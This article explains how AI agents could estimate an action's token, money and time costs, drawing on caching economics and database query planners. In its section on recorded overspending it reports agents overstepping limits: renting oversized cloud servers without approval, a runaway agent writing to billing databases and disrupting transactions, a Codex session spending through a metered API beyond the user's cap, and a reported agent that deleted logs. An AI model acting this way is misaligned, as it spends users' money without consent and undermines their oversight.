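# Teaching AI agents to estimate the resource cost of an action before taking it

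## What an AI agent spends when it acts

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result, and then choosing the next action. Most of these actions are things a person might do at a computer, such as searching the web, opening a file, running a program or querying a database. Each action uses resources. The model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, other companies may charge for services the agent uses, the user waits, and somebody else's server does extra work. The user usually learns the total only after the work is finished.

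For decades, database software has estimated the resources a query will use before running it, and people who build agents would like something similar. They need to know how well agents can predict the resources an action or a whole task will use, and whether an agent should then carry on, look for an approach that uses less, stop, or ask the user for permission. Both questions depend on how agents use resources, and much of that use comes from rereading the same text.

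### The loop, and why the record travels with it

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, so a surrounding program, the harness, does that for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the text, and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first model call to the last, and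 the context is all the text the model receives at a call.

The harness has to send all the text, old and new, with each call because the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's developer interface for its Claude models is stateless by default, so the caller supplies the full history with each request. OpenAI lets developers refer to an earlier reply instead of resending it. Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. Referring to an earlier reply would reduce network traffic, but the model would still have to process the earlier text, which accounts for most of the cost.

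So the context grows with every step. Part of the growth is the model's own output, and the rest comes from tools. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, lists file contents, search results and test logs as examples of tool output.

### What re-reading adds up to

Providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. In English, a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to *Pricing*, Anthropic's price guide for developers.

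Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of context and each call adds 2,000. Leave aside the charge for what the model writes. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the next reads 12,000, and the thirtieth reads 68,000. Over *n* calls the total is

10,000 × *n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For thirty calls that comes to 1,170,000 tokens, and for sixty to 4,140,000. Doubling the calls multiplies the total by about 3.5. The factor is below four only because of the fixed 10,000 tokens at the start, which matter less as the run gets longer. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same law for a conversation that starts empty: if each of *n* turns adds *t* tokens, the total input is *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *n*. When each call adds the same number of tokens, the growth is quadratic, not exponential as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it in *How Do AI Agents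 Spend Your Money?*. Quadratic growth is slower, but still fast enough to make the length of a run the main thing a forecaster needs to know.

### How providers price tokens

A price list has at least three rates. Output tokens cost the most because, as Bai and colleagues explain, the model has to generate them one at a time. Fresh input costs less, and cached input costs the least because the provider has already processed that text and can reuse the result. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for technical work, has list prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The corresponding prices for GPT-6 Astra are $10, $50 and $1 (OpenAI, *Flagship models*).

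Storing text in the cache costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep text for five minutes and twice the input price to keep it for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times for thirty minutes on GPT-6 Astra and 2.5 times for twelve hours.

The table applies these rates to the worked example. The rows with caching assume that each token is written to the cache once, at 1.25 times the input price, and read at the cached rate after that. For Fable 5.2, the 1.25 multiplier comes from an Anthropic guide for earlier models, so the model's two figures with caching are approximate.

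| | 30 calls | 60 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 1,170,000 | 4,140,000 | 3.5 |
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $9.36 | $33.12 | 3.5 |
| Fable 5.2, caching | $0.90 | $2.08 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $11.70 | $41.40 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, caching | $1.95 | $5.61 | 2.9 |

Caching removes most of the cost of re-reading. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation grows linearly with the length of the conversation. The bill still grows faster than linearly, because providers charge for cached tokens and the total number of them grows with the square of the number of calls. In this example, at Fable 5.2's rates, re-reading costs more than all the new text once the agent has made about a hundred calls. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of real coding work with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cached rate was a larger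 share of its input price.

The savings of 83% to 94% in the table are also higher than an agent should expect. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with four models from three providers. Real runs save less because they produce output, which caching does not make cheaper, and because they lose the cache.

Agents easily lose the caching discount, because it covers only an unbroken stretch of text from the start of the context. That stretch must exactly match the start of the stored prompt, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching mistakes in agents. Bolin recalls that a bug in an early version of Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to cause cache misses. If the harness shortens the output of an old step to save space, the provider charges in full for the shortened step and everything after it, as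 *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* shows with a five-call example. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that reuse fell to 1% or lower in applications that rearrange their context at every turn, such as a deep-research agent.

Waiting for a tool can also make the next call more expensive. The sixtieth call of the worked example reads 128,000 tokens. If the harness uses the five-minute cache and the previous tool finished quickly, that input costs about five cents. If the tool was a test program that ran for six minutes, the cache has expired and the same input costs $1.28. Forecasting the bill therefore requires at least a rough estimate of how long the tools will take.

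Many harnesses also shorten the record when it gets too long. Codex replaces it with a shorter version once the number of tokens passes a threshold, which Bolin calls compaction. *Agentic Context Management* points out that in the idealised case where the context never exceeds a fixed size *W*, *n* calls read at most *n* × *W* tokens, and the total grows linearly. But shortening the record gives the text a new beginning that is not yet in the cache, and it may remove details that the agent then has to look up again.

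### The four parts of a footprint

An agent's footprint, meaning everything it uses up, consists of tokens (or the computing behind them), money, time, and load on other people's systems. Tokens are the best documented of these and the easiest to count.

Opening a document mainly uses tokens. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. A web search costs money directly, since both Anthropic and OpenAI charge $10 per thousand searches, plus the tokens in the results. Running a project's test suite takes time. The command and its result may each be only one line, which uses few tokens, but the user may wait twenty minutes. A query to a shared database can put load on a system that other people need. If it makes the database read through a very large table, other people's queries slow down, and this doesn't appear on the agent's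 bill.

The four do not rise and fall together, so a single figure in tokens or dollars can mislead. A careless database query might use fewer tokens than any other step in a run, yet cause more disruption than anything else the agent does that day.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the resources an agent uses into two budgets. The internal budget covers what the agent's own computation may use, mainly tokens, and the external budget covers what its actions may use in the world, such as money, time or storage. Time doesn't fit this division perfectly, since the model's own reasoning takes time too. Load on other systems is external, though often nobody has set a budget for it.

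The distinction helps with prediction because the two kinds of resource use have different causes. The number of tokens a run takes depends a good deal on the model's own behavior, such as how much it writes, how many files it opens and how often it rechecks its work. The cost of a query or a purchase depends on facts outside the model, such as the size of a table or a supplier's price, which the agent may be unable to know without looking. The agent may also have to trade one external resource against another. In a simulated warehouse that Lin and colleagues built from company data, the agent has simultaneous limits on dollars, weeks and storage space, and holding more stock raises revenue but takes up more of that space.

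Even "tokens" must be defined before anyone can predict or limit them. Lin and colleagues count only the tokens that are new at each turn, which gives 128,000 input tokens in the sixty-call example. A provider that counts the whole context again on every call would record 4,140,000. An agent that predicted the smaller number exactly could still badly underestimate the bill.

### Estimates, budgets and hard caps

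An estimate is a prediction of what something will cost, and it can be wrong. A budget is a decision about how much to spend at most. A hard cap is a limit that software outside the model enforces by stopping the run, even if the agent is in the middle of a task. For example, a user might expect a job to cost $3, be willing to spend up to $5, and set a hard cap of $6.

Some caps on an agent's resource use apply to a single step, and others apply to the whole run. A developer who calls a Claude model sets a maximum length for each reply. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages has an optional limit on how much of a page enters the context, which guards against opening something very large by accident. Lin and colleagues capped whole runs. They limited tokens in two of their four test settings, a box-pushing puzzle and a search task, and set a limit of 160 turns on a set of software repair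 tasks. They count a run that exceeds its cap as a failure.

A spending cap limits the loss, but by the time it stops the agent, the money has been spent and the user may have no usable result. If the job needed only one more step, slightly more money would have finished it. Choosing a sensible cap therefore requires an estimate of what the job will cost, and so does noticing halfway through that the job will exceed the cap.

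### The cost of an action and the cost of the task

The text an action brings in stays in the agent's context, and the model reads it again at every later call. A result of *a* tokens that arrives with *m* calls still to come adds *a* × *m* tokens of reading. Adding up a fixed amount for each action therefore gives a poor estimate of a task's total resource use.

If an agent opens a 125,000-token research paper just before its final call, it adds 125,000 tokens to the run. If it opens the paper with forty calls still to come, it adds five million. At Fable 5.2's prices, those five million tokens would cost $40 without caching, or about $2.20 if the cache held throughout. The agent therefore can't estimate the cost of opening the paper without also estimating how much longer the run will last.

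Some actions create costs unrelated to the agent's context. Anthropic charges for running time on containers, which are small isolated machines where a model can run code. If a request includes files, the charge can apply even when the model never uses the container, because loading the files starts it. In the simulated warehouse, drawing on credit increases available cash now but creates repayments later.

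A rented server is the clearest example. OpenAI's largest hosted container, with 64 gigabytes of memory, costs $1.92 for twenty minutes, or $5.76 an hour. The command to start a machine might be a hundred tokens long, which costs half a cent at GPT-6 Astra's output price. If an agent starts an ordinary cloud server at the same hourly rate on a Friday evening, and nobody remembers it until Monday morning, sixty hours later, the server will have cost $345.60. An estimate that covered only the command would have missed that cost. A hard cap on the agent's tokens would not have helped either, because it would have stopped the agent but left the server running.

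## Recorded cases of agents overspending

The forgotten server was an invented example, but agents have run up real bills in much the same way. The recorded cases from 2026 fall roughly into three kinds. In some, the agent chose something far too large for the job, which a check of the price list would have shown beforehand. In others, the agent got stuck in a loop and made no progress. Loops are hard to predict, but software can often detect them by counting repeated steps. In the rest, the agent passed work to other agents or programs, and nobody added up what they spent.

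### Five large servers for a hobby network

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a network run by hobbyists who want to practise with the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, the agent posted a request on the site where members register, saying that its user, JertLinc, wanted it to join and build an index of the network. JertLinc had given it a key to an Amazon Web Services account. The key would expire the following week, so the agent had a deadline.

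The agent then proposed to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It rented five Amazon servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The account had no spending limit, and nobody had to approve the servers. JertLinc shut the agent down after about a day, complaining of "much charges on card" in a message quoted by Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell. Soon afterwards, an email to the network's mailing list gave the bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations. Cross reports that Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

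Much of this was predictable. Servers of that size rent for a few dollars an hour, so five of them cost more for one day than the small server would for a year. The scanning speed should also have been a warning, because cloud companies charge for data sent out. At 20 gigabits per second, a day's traffic comes to 216,000 gigabytes, which would cost $10,800 at an assumed five cents a gigabyte. There is no sign that the agent ever reached that speed, but its plan contained the numbers needed for the estimate.

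The servers in the plan don't account for the bill, though. Spread over five servers and 24 hours, $6,531 is about $54 per server per hour, many times the normal rent. Cross attributes most of the bill to a loop in which the agent resubmitted the same setup file whenever the setup failed, and each attempt started duplicate servers and other paid equipment. A price list would have shown that the plan was oversized, but not how many times the agent would carry it out.

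Lan Tian writes that members of the chat channel also pushed the bill up on purpose, silently agreeing to waste the agent's tokens and Amazon resources. One asked it to calculate how long scanning an enormous block of addresses would take. The $6,531 bill is therefore a poor measure of the agent's own misjudgment.

Kelly points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and JertLinc's own statements, because outsiders cannot readily check the original messages. Cross's article mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator, so its explanation about repeated setups and its report of a reduced bill may also be unreliable.

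### An account that refilled itself

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was out to dinner when he checked his phone and saw that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins had set his prepaid account to add $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out. He had no spending limit, although many of his staff do and must ask for approval to exceed it.

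Jenkins blamed using expensive models for simple work and having long conversations that drifted towards results he didn't want. A price list would have helped with choosing models, and he has since moved basic sums to a cheaper one. The drift was harder to foresee, partly because he was encouraging it. Spending from a prepaid account normally stops when the money runs out, but the automatic refill removed that limit.

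### A loop over one bad value

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned security company's own field work, describes a far more expensive case. A global financial-services company had an agent that investigated anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null, a marker for a missing value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for the trade press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in detail.

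That is roughly $3.33 a call. An estimate beforehand that repairing one record might take ten calls, or $33, would have been too low by a factor of 1,500. It would still have been useful, because the agent was making more than four calls a second and would have passed the estimate within three seconds. Churchill argues that the company needed a ceiling on spending and on the rate of calls, checked before each call. If the calls were evenly spaced, a limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent within the first minute, after it had spent about $670.

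The $50,000 also leaves out part of the damage. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and its attempts disrupted live transactions. Churchill doesn't say who noticed the problem or which services the agent was calling. Four calls a second is very fast for an agent that waits for a model's reply before each step, so it was probably running many calls at once or calling something other than a language model. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the story with it.

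Some loops are harder to spot because the agent produces something slightly different each time. In *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a user describes leaving Codex to work overnight on a job that should have been well defined. By morning it had used the remaining 80% or more of the user's weekly allowance and over $700 in extra credits, and had done almost no work. It had written thirteen sets of preparatory files, nine of them numbered revisions, for a job meant to be a single piece of work. The job's recorded scope had grown from 35 file paths to 112.

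A check for identical calls might have missed this, since each revision was new text. The growing list of paths was a better signal. Any estimate made for 35 paths was out of date by the time the list reached 66, and the agent could have reported that. The user's spending cap eventually stopped the run, but it covered only money, not the weekly allowance. The explanation of what went wrong comes from Codex's own review of the night, so it deserves less trust than the charges.

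### Work passed on to other programs

In mid-July 2026, a developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which limits usage but doesn't bill per token. One session wrote Python programs that sent the work to OpenAI's separate, metered service, using a key from a configuration file in the working folder. The programs could also use Google's Gemini models, and the developer was charged for those as well. The developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, includes billing exports and excerpts from the session's transcript, making this the best-documented case here.

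In a single day the programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. OpenAI charged the developer's card three times to top up the account. July's bill came to $812.47, although the developer had set a $600 spending limit. The developer discovered the charges on the billing page. Codex's log did not record this usage because the Python programs had contacted the services directly.

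The developer writes that the session hit its subscription limit and then switched to the paid service. But the line numbers in the post place the program code at the top of the saved transcript and the limit notice at the very end, so the session may have started spending money before its allowance ran out.

This bill was probably the easiest of these to predict. The average request cost about 24 cents, and the agent tried six items of one type before going further. It also had the number of items to process. One batch contained 1,367, which would cost about $320 at one request each. The agent could have multiplied the cost per item in its trial by the number of items and shown the developer the estimate, but it had no instruction to ask before spending. The developer had told the sessions not to use the ChatGPT website. The developer hadn't thought to mention the metered service, after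 getting used to another agent, Claude Code, that always asked first.

Codex also lacked a way to limit total usage when an agent started other agents. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026) explains that each sub-agent called the model independently, and that nothing added up their usage or could stop them all. Test versions released around August 2026 introduced a shared budget. It would presumably still have missed the July charges, since the Python programs were not sub-agents of Codex and Codex did not count their usage.

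Giving work to many agents is not in itself overspending. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Steinberger, the developer of the OpenClaw agent, posted a bill of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days. His team of three ran about a hundred Codex agents to review code and look for security problems. His employer, OpenAI, covers the cost. The $453 bill was much smaller, but nobody had agreed to it.

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports a much larger case of delegation, in which a Codex agent started 826 child tasks after a request to check a user interface. The $78,000 is an estimate, and the story has no known first-hand source, such as a post by the user or a statement from OpenAI.

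Estimates based on a user's own records can be far too high. *GPT-5.6*, another forum post about Codex, reported 9.31 billion tokens in local logs and at first called them "billed tokens". It then withdrew the phrase because 97.9% were old text read again from the cache. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, 9.31 billion tokens would cost about $93,000 as fresh input, but between $11,000 and $12,000 with that share cached.

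### How common overspending is

These cases don't show how often agents overspend, because we don't know how many runs ended normally. The rate of serious overspending could be one run in a hundred or one in a million. The reports are also selective, since people write about striking bills and rarely about ordinary ones, and some companies probably keep their worst bills private.

Lichtenberg cites a survey by WitnessAI, which sells software for controlling how businesses use AI. It found that 68% of US companies had gone over budget on at least some AI projects in the past year, and a third said this happened "mostly or always". The figures cover all AI projects, not just agents, and a project can go over budget because more employees used it than expected. Lichtenberg also repeats reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and that Amazon spent $500 million on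 AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps. Greater employee use than expected may explain these cases too.

Cross cites an April 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The report found that most enterprises running agents had at least one incident involving them in the previous year, and that more than a third of the incidents led to direct financial loss. An incident could be a data leak or a deleted file, so these figures don't measure overspending either.

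A large bill doesn't by itself show that an agent overspent. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents use more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). The DN42 bill would be less than a normal day's spending for one of them. Some surprise bills come from theft rather than from anything an agent did. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who run models on stolen accounts and leave the victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges.

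Complete usage records are more informative because they include ordinary runs. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines 3,808 Codex sessions from the software company's archive. The 52 sessions that used goal mode, in which Codex keeps working until it reaches a goal, consumed half of all input tokens. Ivan Oparin, the company's chief executive, attributes this to repeated checks while Codex waited for something to finish. Codex restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and the model reread hundreds of thousands of tokens at every check.

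On average, a goal-mode session read about 72 times as much as an ordinary session. This imbalance is a serious problem for anyone forecasting resource use, because the average over all 3,808 sessions would be about twice what an ordinary session used and about one thirty-seventh of what a goal-mode session used. The data come from one company's archive, and its staff may have saved goal mode for their biggest jobs.

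## How database query planners estimate cost before running a query

Database queries also vary widely in how much work they require. One query may fetch a single customer's address, while another reads every order a company has ever taken. The two can look much alike because SQL, the standard language for querying databases, describes the result but not the method. The database's query planner, or optimizer, chooses the method by estimating the cost of each candidate.

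*Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues, 1979) describes how System R, an experimental database at IBM, estimated the cost of a query before running it. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, still follows the same basic design.

### From stored statistics to a chosen plan

The planner starts with statistics that the database collected earlier. System R stored the number of rows in each table, the number of disk pages (four-kilobyte blocks) those rows filled, and the number of distinct values in each index. An index is a sorted list that lets the database find rows by value without reading the whole table. These statistics could be out of date because System R refreshed them only when somebody ran a command. Updating them at every change would have held up other users. PostgreSQL takes its statistics from a random sample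 of each table.

The planner uses the statistics to estimate how many rows will pass each filter in the query. If a column had 50 distinct values, System R assumed that a filter for one of them would keep a fiftieth of the rows. Where it had no statistics, it used a fixed guess, such as a tenth for "equals" and a third for "greater than". Selinger and colleagues admitted that the figure of one third had no particular significance. When rows had to pass two filters, System R multiplied the two fractions, which is correct only if the filters are independent.

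Next, a formula turns rows and pages into a cost. In System R it was

cost = pages fetched + *W* × rows retrieved,

where *W* set the weight of processor work against disk work. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, a page of its documentation, gives the corresponding formula for reading a whole table. With the default settings it is

cost = 1.0 × pages read + 0.01 × rows scanned.

The example table has 345 pages and 10,000 rows, so reading all of it costs 345 for the pages plus 100 for the rows, or 445 in total. The units are arbitrary, but by convention one unit is the cost of reading one page in sequence.

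Finally, the planner compares the alternatives and chooses the one with the lowest estimated cost. If only 100 of those 10,000 rows match a query, a full scan still has to read and check every row, which brings its estimated cost to 470. Finding the 100 rows through an index has an estimated cost of about 225, so PostgreSQL uses the index. If 7,000 rows match, PostgreSQL uses the full scan, because fetching rows one by one costs more per row than reading the table in order.

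Many queries also join tables, for example to match customers with their orders. One way is to take each row from the first table and look up its matches in the second. The estimated cost is the cost of reading the first table, plus the cost of one lookup times the number of rows found in that table. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, this is 39.38 + 10 × 7.90 = 118.38, and a little processor time raises it to 118.50. If the first table supplied 1,000 rows instead of the expected 10, the lookups alone would cost about 7,900.

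The order of the joins matters too, and ten tables can be joined in 3,628,800 orders. Selinger and colleagues avoided examining them all. Once some of the tables have been joined, the best way to add the next one doesn't depend on the order in which the earlier ones were joined. So for each set of tables, of which there are only 1,024 when a query joins ten, the planner can keep the plan it estimates will use the fewest resources, along with a few that deliver rows in a useful order, and discard the rest. For two tables, planning took about as much work as 5 to 20 retrievals from the database, and a program that ran the same query many times could reuse the plan.

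### A worked example

By PostgreSQL's formula, a full scan of a table with 1,000,000 rows stored in 10,000 pages costs 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 units, excluding the cost of checking filters. If a query has two filters that each keep 1% of the rows, an index on both columns lets the database fetch only the matching rows, at 4 units each because they are scattered across the disk.

Assuming the two filters are independent, the planner estimates that the query will return 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100 rows and that the index plan will cost 400 units. But if every row that passes the first filter also passes the second, 10,000 rows remain.

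| Plan | Estimated cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 400 | 40,000 |
| Full scan | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The planner picks the index, and the query costs a hundred times the estimate and twice as much as the plan the planner rejected. The statistics for each column are exactly right, and the error comes from multiplying them as if the columns were independent.

The two plans cost the same at 5,000 rows, so the planner only has to estimate correctly whether the row count is above or below 5,000. If the true number were 100 and the planner estimated 1,000, it would be wrong by a factor of ten and still choose the right plan.

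Filters on real data often overlap like this. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for cars with the model "Accord" and the make "Honda", in which the second condition excludes no further rows. PostgreSQL's *Multivariate Statistics Examples* demonstrates the error on a table of 10,000 rows with two identical columns. The planner estimates that the query will return one row, and it returns 100. Collecting joint statistics on the two columns corrects this, but somebody has to know which columns to specify. A table with 20 columns has 190 possible pairs, and the more detailed kinds of joint statistics take extra time to build and use.

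### How the errors grow with each join

Leis, Gubichev and colleagues tested the row estimates of five database systems on real data about films and actors in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015). They wrote 113 queries with between 3 and 16 joins each and compared every system's estimates for the intermediate results with the true row counts. They measured the error as a ratio called the q-error. If the true number is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 both have a q-error of 10.

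PostgreSQL estimated filters on a single table well. Its median q-error was 1.00, which is perfect, and 95% of its estimates were within a factor of about six. Joins were much harder to estimate. The table shows the share of estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, for PostgreSQL and for the best of the five systems, a commercial product that Leis and colleagues do not name.

| Joins | PostgreSQL | Best system |
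|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

Errors compound because the estimate for each join starts from the estimate for the one before. If each join makes the estimate too low by another factor of three, the estimate after four joins is too low by a factor of 81. The independence assumption also causes larger errors across joins than within one table. Actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films, but the birthplace and the film's country are in different tables, and none of the five systems could detect the correlation. Even for one simple query with a true result of 2,600 rows, PostgreSQL estimated 3, 9, 128 or 310, depending on the order in which the query listed its tables and conditions.

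More recent versions of PostgreSQL still make large errors. *Hollywood* (Iachnyk, Stoian and Kipf, 2026) ran the same film queries on version 16.14 and compared the estimate for each complete query with the true number of rows. The median q-error was 261, and the 95th percentile was about 11,500. On single tables, using a smaller sample of the film data, the median was again 1.00. The 2015 study also counted intermediate results, so this isn't an exact replication, but both found that large errors begin when queries join tables.

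PostgreSQL's errors on this data are mostly underestimates. On a simpler set of film queries, *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) found that PostgreSQL's estimates were too low for more than 80% of subqueries with two joins and more than 98% of those with four. The average q-error at four joins was above 68,000, though a few very large errors can dominate such an average. Multiplying every estimate to correct for this would be a mistake. In *Still Asking*, Leis and colleagues report that on SQLStorm, a newer collection of queries, planners tend to overestimate as the number of joins increases.

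### Choosing well with bad estimates

Leis and colleagues altered PostgreSQL so that they could supply the true row counts, then compared the running times with those under its own estimates. Despite large errors in the estimates, about 65% of the queries took less than twice as long with them as with the true counts. But about 5% took between ten and a hundred times as long, and another 5% took more than a hundred times as long.

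In most of the worst cases, PostgreSQL had chosen a join method that compares every row of one table with every row of another, because it had estimated very few rows. This method is barely faster than the alternative when the estimate is right, and can be disastrously slow when the estimate is far too low. Leis and colleagues switched it off and let the database enlarge its working tables during the query. With few indexes, and no improvement in the estimates, fewer than 4% of queries then took more than twice as long as they did with true row counts. When the researchers added more indexes, the figure rose to about 40%, because the planner had more chances to choose a bad plan.

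The cost formula was a smaller source of error than the row count estimates. Given the true row counts, PostgreSQL's formula predicted running time with a median error of 38%. *Still Asking* quotes Guy Lohman, a veteran of query planning at IBM, whose experience was similar. He put errors from the cost model at 30% at most and errors from row counts at "many orders of magnitude".

In preliminary results, Selinger and colleagues found that System R's predicted costs were often wrong in absolute terms, but that it still picked the plan with the lowest actual cost in a large majority of cases. A planner can therefore choose well with inaccurate costs, as long as they put the plans in the right order.

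A more recent experiment found that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared PostgreSQL's formula with seven machine-learning models that predict a query's running time from records of earlier queries. The learned models had smaller typical errors. The researchers then generated every possible join order for 70 queries and, for each query, ran the one that each model ranked best. The fastest join orders would have taken 446 seconds in total. Those chosen by PostgreSQL 10's formula took 518 seconds, compared with 530 for the best learned model and 830 for the worst. PostgreSQL 16 did slightly worse than the best learned model, so PostgreSQL's formula has no clear lead over all the learned models. Given the true row counts, both versions of PostgreSQL made choices within about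 1% of the optimum.

Heinrich and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. It came from queries that a planner had already optimized, so it included few bad plans, and the models were poor at recognizing them. A model can also rank most plans correctly and still choose badly, because it takes the plan with the lowest estimate, and that can be a terrible plan it has underestimated.

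### Getting an estimate without running the query

In PostgreSQL, a user can put EXPLAIN before a query to see the chosen plan without running the query. The output lists each step with its estimated cost, row count and average row width in bytes, and is also available in machine-readable formats. The cost doesn't include converting the results to text and sending them to the user, because choosing another plan wouldn't reduce that work.

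Providers of cloud data warehouses, which are large databases rented as a service, have more reason to give forecasts in the units they bill for. Under its on-demand pricing, Google's BigQuery charges by the number of bytes a query reads, and Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* recommends checking the estimate before running anything. A program can request a dry run, which immediately returns the number of bytes the query would process. Bytes are easier to forecast than rows because BigQuery stores each column separately and normally reads all of every column a query names, regardless of how many rows pass the filters.

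BigQuery can also limit how many bytes a job processes. If a job tries to exceed the limit, BigQuery cancels it and charges nothing, according to *MaximumBytesBilled*, a documentation page for CData's software that connects programs to BigQuery. There is no limit by default, and in CData's software the setting applies only to certain kinds of job, not to ordinary queries. Google Cloud also lets customers set daily quotas for a project or a user. Once a quota is used up, no more queries can run until it renews.

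A BigQuery dry run estimates how many bytes a query will read, but not how long it will occupy slots, the units of processing power that customers pay for when they reserve capacity. In *Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses*, Pathak (2026) built a model that predicts this time from the query's text, its structure and the volume of data. Pathak trained it on 749 queries from seven company environments and tested it on 746 queries from two others.

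The model's average error was 1.17 slot-minutes, against 5.96 for a forecaster that always guessed the mean. That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because 464 of the test queries used almost no processing and were easy to get right. On the other 282, the model's error was 3.10, compared with 4.95 for guessing the mean and 4.54 for guessing the median. Customers would most want a warning about the longest queries, but on the 22 longest, each of at least 20 slot-minutes, the model's error was 19.45, worse than the 16.48 from guessing the mean.

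Pathak suggests that long queries depend heavily on factors nobody can know beforehand, such as how many other queries are competing for slots and how unevenly the data is spread. That may be true, but the model's 749 training queries probably included few very long ones. One of the model's inputs also shows whether the result came from a cache, which Pathak says is known only once a query is running. If that input came from records of finished queries, predictions made before a query runs would be somewhat less accurate.

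### What an agent lacks

A planner chooses from a short list of operations. PostgreSQL has a few ways of reading a table and three main ways of joining two, and its developers have written a cost formula for each. By contrast, an agent with access to a command line can run any program on the machine. Some tools, such as web search, have fixed prices, but no general formula gives the cost of running a project's tests or asking another agent for help.

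An agent also tends to start without statistics. In an unfamiliar codebase, it doesn't know how many files mention a certain function, how long those files are, or whether the tests take ten seconds or twenty minutes. It could find out some of this with little work, for instance by listing file sizes before opening any files. Databases increasingly have the same problem. Leis and colleagues note in *Still Asking* that statistics are scarcer in modern cloud storage than in older company databases.

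A query specifies the whole job, so the planner can lay out every step and add up the costs before starting. An agent usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. When it starts fixing a bug, it doesn't know whether the fix will take one edit or twenty, so it can't predict how many times it will reread the first file it opens.

Every correct plan for a query also returns the same rows, so the planner can choose on cost alone. An agent's approach that uses fewer resources may give a worse answer or fail altogether, so the agent also needs to estimate the chance of success, which query planners don't do.

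### What an agent can borrow

For many everyday choices, an agent only needs to rank its options by resource use. It doesn't have to predict exact token counts to see that searching a long file for one word will use fewer tokens than reading the whole file. Staying within a budget is harder because the agent has to estimate the actual amount. If it has $5 left, it needs to know whether the cheaper of two approaches costs $3 or $30. An agent asking for permission also needs such an estimate, since the user will want a figure.

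The experience with risky joins suggests that when an estimate is poor, an agent should prefer a predictable approach to one that saves a little if the estimate is right but wastes a lot of resources if it is wrong. For instance, it could ask for the first 200 lines of a log of unknown length, even though reading the whole log at once would save a step if the log were short.

An agent can also revise its plan as it learns the real costs. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) found that a database could get much of the benefit of perfect estimates by replanning partway through a query. But replanning can also lead to a worse choice, a problem database researchers call "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". Once the true cost of the current plan is known, that plan often looks worse than untried alternatives whose costs are still underestimated. *Still Asking* describes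 how this led to poor decisions in an IBM system that learned from the queries it ran. An agent that has spent $4 on one approach could make the same mistake by switching to another that it optimistically estimates will cost $2.

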